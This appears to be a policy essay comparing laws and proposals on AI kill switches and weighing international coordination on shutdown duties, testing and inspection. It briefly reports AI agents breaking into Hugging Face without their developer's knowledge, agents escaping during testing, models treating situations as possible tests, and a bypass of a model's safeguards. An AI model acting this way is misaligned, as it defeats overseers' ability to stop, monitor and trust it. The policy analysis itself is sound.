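A single international rule would have to reconcile laws, bills and proposals that have the same aim but differ in most other ways. The table lists the main ones, with laws in force first.

| Rule | Who has duties | What must be stoppable | Who may order a stop | Who tests | Open-weight copies | Sanction | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
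| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers selling in the EU | Nothing explicitly | European Commission, by requesting a withdrawal | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Duties for the developer, but no way to stop downloaded copies | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| China's interim measures | Companies serving the public in China | The public service | Chinese authorities | Security assessment for some services | Only inside a public service | Suspension of the service | In force |
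| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and users of systems with sensitive uses | The individual system | Staff of the organisation using it | Mostly the developer | Yes, inside such a system | Fines | Law, applies from December 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | Member countries | Nothing specific | Nobody | Each country decides | Not mentioned | None | Not yet in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers of hosted models | The model, or a user's access to it | Developer or Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody until after an order | No | Up to $20 million a day | Pending US bill |
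| British last-resort clause | Data-centre operators | A data centre, or an AI system in it | Secretary of State | Operators, through exercises | Yes, on British machines | Criminal offence | Amendment the government opposes |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Nothing announced | Nobody | Auditors the companies hire | Not specified | None | Voluntary |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Not specified | Not specified | Independent experts | Not specified | None announced | Political proposal |
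| AI Red Lines | Countries | Any AI system, immediately | Not specified | Possibly an international body | In effect banned | Not specified | Campaign proposal |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Countries that join | Training runs and registered chips | An American-Chinese council and its technical body | International inspectors | Further training, but not use on a few chips | Sanctions, then possibly force | Researchers' draft |

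Most of these texts assume that people should be able to intervene, and several put the main duty on a few large companies. But no law in force requires a developer to prove that it can stop a frontier model. The EU can ask a company to withdraw a model and China can suspend a service, but both rely on the company having a working switch.

The thresholds conflict. The company in Singapore used 3 × 10^25 operations to train the model that books shipments in Rotterdam. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk. The American bill wouldn't cover it, because the computing power would have cost only about $42 million to rent. The training run used thirty times as many operations as the draft treaty would allow.

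A developer can meet different thresholds by obeying the strictest, but it can't comply with both governments when one demands what the other forbids. The European Commission can require a developer to hand over a model's weights. In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department ended the order before the Commission's powers began in August, so the two rules never applied at the same time. If they had, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to comply with a Commission demand for either model's weights.

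### Why countries might want the same rule

The usual case for harmonisation has four premises: models and their copies cross borders, countries with strict rules fear falling behind, developers move to countries with lax rules, and one shared test costs less than many separate ones. Some of these premises are much stronger than others, and they don't all support the same kind of agreement.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI safety needs coordinated international action because harms cross borders, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. He is clearly right about agents on the open internet and files that anyone can download, but this premise justifies less than people often claim. If an agent on a server in Brazil is attacking a hospital in Manchester, the hospital needs someone in Brazil who has the power to switch the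 server off and a reason to respond. Brazil can provide that without adopting Britain's fines or its definition of a frontier model.

A government that regulates AI alone may fear that its developers will lose ground to foreign competitors. Suppose one country makes every new model wait three weeks for an outside test, and developers replace their best models every fifteen weeks. The wait would take up a fifth of each model's time at the frontier. A common rule would remove this disadvantage by making competitors wait too, but only if it covered the competitors that the government is worried about. American officials worry mostly about China, so a rule that covered only the United States and Europe would leave them nearly as reluctant to require the test as before.

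The fear is also a better argument against long tests and pauses than against switches, since a yearly drill might take an afternoon.

The claim that developers will move to lax countries is fairly weak for finished products. The EU's rules apply to anyone who sells a model there, so a developer can't escape them by moving its head office from Paris to Dubai. The specialist staff and enormous data centres it needs are also hard to move. Companies are more likely to withhold a product from a strict market than to relocate. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next multimodal model in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable, although its complaint was mainly about data-protection law.

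A common rule would probably do the most good in testing before release, where this year's best-known incidents all began. The EU's duties may not cover an unreleased model, and the American bill almost certainly wouldn't. A company with data centres in several countries could run its riskiest agents wherever it wouldn't have to report an escape, without moving any staff.

A shared test would mostly save people's time. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes ten specialists three weeks, and five developers each release four models a year. Evaluating every model once would keep about 13 specialists busy full time. If ten countries each did their own evaluations, they would need about 130 in total. The EU's whole evaluation unit had 36 people in July.

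Some repetition is still useful. If one test has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, a second independent test raises the chance to 84%, but a tenth adds almost nothing. Two or three different tests that every country accepted would be better than one or ten.

Without an agreement, developers may face competing regimes led by the G7 and China. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that such a divide could split technical standards and disrupt AI supply chains. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, says today's fragmented rules send mixed signals to investors and developers, according to Digital Watch.

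### Objections to a common rule

Many governments don't want an international body supervising their companies. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026, G20 members backed an American-led push to rely on existing regulators rather than create new AI watchdogs. The American technology adviser Michael Kratsios had urged the group to regulate lightly, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

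Under a common rule, though, each country could give the work to a regulator it already has instead of creating a new one, as it can under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Having no agreement also protects sovereignty poorly, since the American order in June cut off users in every country without giving their governments a say. These replies are convincing for testing and incident reports but less so for shutdown orders. A large country is unlikely to let foreigners order a shutdown on its territory, but it might accept a duty to consider another country's request and answer within a few hours.

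Another objection is that governments would be setting standards before the science is ready. Faisal quotes UK AISI's directors as telling Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. A critic could reasonably ask how governments can write a worldwide standard for something nobody knows how to do. They might choose a poor test and then need years to replace it.

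Negotiators could put the aims in the treaty and the tests in an annex that is easier to change. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without every country having to ratify the change, and they have done so several times. The US House of Representatives bill would do something similar domestically by requiring Homeland Security to update the bill's main definitions every year.

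Some duties don't depend on the missing science, because engineers already know how to time a shutdown, keep a log and report an escape. It would be premature to set a worldwide maximum failure rate for stop commands, because recent models often treat their situation as a possible test.

Critics also worry that large companies will write rules that small ones can't afford. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but doesn't want them used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Compliance does cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A programme that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 25% at one that earns $20 million.

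A revenue threshold would protect smaller companies. A fee proportional to revenue could pay for the tests, so that a company growing past the threshold wouldn't suddenly face the full cost. Neither measure helps a developer that publishes its weights, and a strict shutdown duty would favour companies that host their models. The leading ones are American, so China would probably suspect that the duty was meant to favour them.

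A fairer rule would make whoever runs a copy of a model responsible for stopping it. Developers of open-weight models would face stricter tests before release, because they can't withdraw a model afterwards. The rule would still treat open-weight and closed developers differently, but for a reason unrelated to their nationality. People who ignore the law could still run their copies.

The objection with the most precedent is that countries will agree only on the weakest terms. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a nonbinding recommendation on AI ethics. Chan and Alden call this problem "hollowness" and see it as a risk for new mechanisms such as the UN's scientific panel on AI.

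Supporters can reply that a weak agreement sets only a minimum, and that any country can do more. This is sound if the text is clear about it, but waiting for an agreement can delay better national laws. Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British companies could therefore go another year without a binding rule while diplomats negotiate the Manchester Compact, which may require very little. Britain could avoid this by passing a law first and offering it to other countries as a draft.

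Finally, a switch shared by several governments would attract both hackers and politicians. Suppose 20 governments could each order a model off worldwide, and each had a 1% chance per year of misusing this power or losing it to an attacker. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 18% a year. If every order needed two governments, the chance of two failing in the same year would be under 2%. That assumes the failures are independent, but close allies might misuse the power together, and one attacker might break into two governments that use the same software. Getting a second government to agree would also take time in an emergency.

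Ordinary cooperation doesn't require a shared switch. Companies can keep their own switches, governments can keep authority over the machines on their territory, and an international agreement can set out who may ask whom for a shutdown. A government could still abuse its power at home, but that risk exists without a treaty.

### Depending on a foreign government's switch

For most countries, the greater worry is a kill switch that someone else controls. The leading hosted models are American, and the June order against Anthropic showed their foreign users what the American government can do.

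The order followed a warning from another American company, according to public reports that Mayer Brown summarises. Researchers had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to the models' full hacking abilities. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

After the worldwide shutdown, access returned in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could supply the model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). An American power company could therefore have regained access up to four days before a British or Kenyan one, a delay that could matter a great deal during a cyberattack.

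The legal basis was thin. The department relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to apply that rule to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the department had also said that using software over the internet wasn't an export. One customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order cancelled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also criticises the use of a secret letter, sent without warning, to withdraw a technology from the whole world.

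Lieu complains that the government had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". Graduated controls like those in his bill would fill that gap, but a president could use them to cut off only foreigners, which would be politically much easier than cutting off Americans as well.

Countries that rely heavily on American models would have trouble replacing them. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge finds that British public services tend to buy AI from established technology companies, which deepens their dependence. British peers proposed a domestic kill switch in September, but according to the headline of Kelly's ITPro article, it would solve only half the problem if firms didn't reduce their reliance on foreign technology. Although Britain can switch off a dangerous system on its own soil, it can't restore an American system that has been shut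 down.

An international agreement could make this sort of order less harmful. It could require a government to warn other governments, give its reasons within a few days, and use the narrowest stop available. It could also require developers to keep an older model ready for customers to fall back on. These rules would not restrain a government determined to act, because treaties usually have exceptions for national security. But the agreement would make an improvised order harder to defend and give foreign governments somewhere to complain.

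Opponents of kill switches can fairly reply that a worldwide duty to build them would make government shutdown orders seem normal. Hosted models can already be switched off, so the duty would add little capability. The more serious danger is that customers will look for AI that nobody else can turn off. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it whatever Washington decides. Its model would be roughly half a year behind the best in cyber tasks, but many customers might gladly accept that after a second episode like the one in June. Governments that used their switches carelessly would therefore push more customers toward models that governments can't turn off.

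### How likely inspectors must be to catch a cheat

An agreement also has to make cheating unattractive. Suppose a government gains 10 from breaking the rule if nobody finds out and loses 40 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p*, or 10 − 50*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 20%. The government can expect to gain 5 if the chance of detection is 10%, and to lose 5 if it is 30%.

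Inspectors can combine several methods to reach 20%. If five independent checks each have a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding is about 23%. A customs record, an informant and a satellite photograph might each be weak evidence alone but together still deter somebody.

But the loss of 40 assumes that detection always leads to punishment. If other countries punish only half of the cheats they catch, and the rest keep their gains, the chance of detection has to be above 40% to deter cheating. The draft superintelligence treaty gives the United States and China vetoes, so each might have only the other's unofficial response to fear.

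The gain is even harder to estimate. A government that thought a secret lead in AI was worth 200 would be deterred only by a detection chance above 83%. The calculation also values obeying the rule at zero, but a government that expects its rival to cheat may value it at −5, which raises the threshold from 20% to 30%. Distrust therefore means that inspectors need a higher chance of detecting cheating, even if nobody has cheated yet.

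False accusations are missing as well. Suppose 2 sites out of 100 are breaking the rule, and inspectors have a 20% chance of catching each of them and a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each honest site. On average, inspectors would make 0.4 correct accusations and about one false one, so roughly seven in ten accusations would be wrong. That error rate would be a nuisance if an accusation led to a second inspection, but intolerable if it led to a military strike.

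On the other side, secret development is dangerous for the country doing it. A government could lose control of its hidden model, and its own hospitals might be the first to be harmed. A government that believes this danger is real has a reason to obey the rule even without inspectors.

The calculation covers only deliberate cheating. OpenAI didn't weigh the chance of detection when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because it didn't know they were doing it. For failures like that, requiring companies to monitor agents would probably help more than a heavier penalty.

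### Four ways to coordinate

Governments could adopt identical rules, agree on minimum standards, accept one another's tests, or go ahead without some of the major powers. These options can overlap.

Under full harmonisation, the developer in Singapore would face the same threshold, test and penalty in every market. This would save it the most trouble, but any mistake in the rule would affect every country at once. The US would have to accept something like the EU's AI Act, or the EU would have to weaken it. Even EU members have enforced the same kill-switch rule for trading in different ways. Full harmonisation seems very unlikely in the next few years, and it would achieve little that a good minimum standard couldn't.

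Aviation has used minimum standards since the 1940s. Under the Chicago Convention, a country must recognise a foreign aircraft's certificate if the requirements behind it were at least as strict as the international minimum. It can be stricter with its own aircraft. A minimum for AI might include a time limit for stopping a model, a yearly drill with an outside observer, and incident reports within 72 hours, all applying from the testing stage. Most of these requirements already exist in some law or bill. The Singapore developer would still have extra duties in the EU, and a country could still attract business by doing no more than the minimum. But countries with no rule at all would gain one, and that would be the largest improvement.

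Mutual recognition of tests would leave national laws unchanged. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted one another's laboratory data on chemical safety, as long as the laboratory followed agreed methods. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. Separating testing from approval would suit AI well, because the EU and the United States could rely on the same shutdown test even if they disagreed about whether one failure in a thousand was acceptable.

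Such a system needs trust, which a bad test can destroy. Regulators elsewhere had relied heavily on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes that killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and the EU followed a day later, while the American regulator waited until March 13. European officials then reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again. An agreement on AI tests would need to let any member repeat a test if it had good reason to doubt the result.

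Foreign evaluators would also need access that their host couldn't withdraw at will. While the June order was in force, UK AISI would apparently have needed an American licence to use Mythos 5. The kill-switch bill has a smaller gap. It exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests, but the US House of Representatives text has no procedure for sharing that information with foreign regulators. An agreement could probably solve both problems by including a standing licence for approved evaluators and a secure way to exchange their results. Other countries seem interested. After UK AISI evaluated an Anthropic model in April, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

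The most disputed option is to start without all the major powers. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against a loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China to join. His think tank, Chatham House, also published *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which recommends that Britain help advance cooperation among middle powers. Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners. These ideas conflict only if the smaller group becomes a substitute for US and Chinese participation rather than a first step towards it.

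A coalition of middle powers could do several useful things by itself. Its members could pool their evaluators, as Donahoe suggests, and promise to stop dangerous agents on their own machines at one another's request. They could also refuse to buy models for public services unless the models passed a shared test. But they couldn't find out what an American or Chinese laboratory was doing with an unreleased model, and for that Krasodomski's condition is hard to avoid.

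Their bargaining power is also uncertain. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. A coalition could similarly close its markets to untested models, but its own companies would then lose access to some of the best AI. Burnham might also not want to endanger Britain's AI defence partnership with the United States for the sake of global rules. He announced at the UN in September that Britain was building the partnership, while he was promoting rules that President Trump rejects, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'*.

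Like-minded countries can also agree quickly on something that changes little. According to Lawfare, the G7 and several other countries set up the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Its 15 founding members pledged to support "responsible and human-centric" AI, which committed them to very little. A shutdown coalition would need to start with a test its members could fail, such as a timed drill.

A shutdown coalition would also have to avoid looking like an alliance against somebody. In November 2026 the United States and nine other participants in the Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded with *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which shows how such a group can look from outside. If the coalition's founders wanted China to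 join later, they could publish their test methods from the start and admit any country that met the same conditions.

It is hard to judge how long the major powers will remain divided. In July, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, argued that the two countries were beginning to agree about catastrophic risks. A Brookings briefing (2026) from the same month described a widening divide between them at the summer's AI summits. Both could be right, because governments can fear the same risks and still disagree about who should supervise whom.

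A disaster might change their minds. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, examine how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommend that governments prepare for one. Governments negotiating in the week after a disaster would probably adopt whatever text was ready. A coalition that had spent a year timing shutdowns and comparing test results could offer them a text that worked. Without one, they might issue an emergency order like the one in June.
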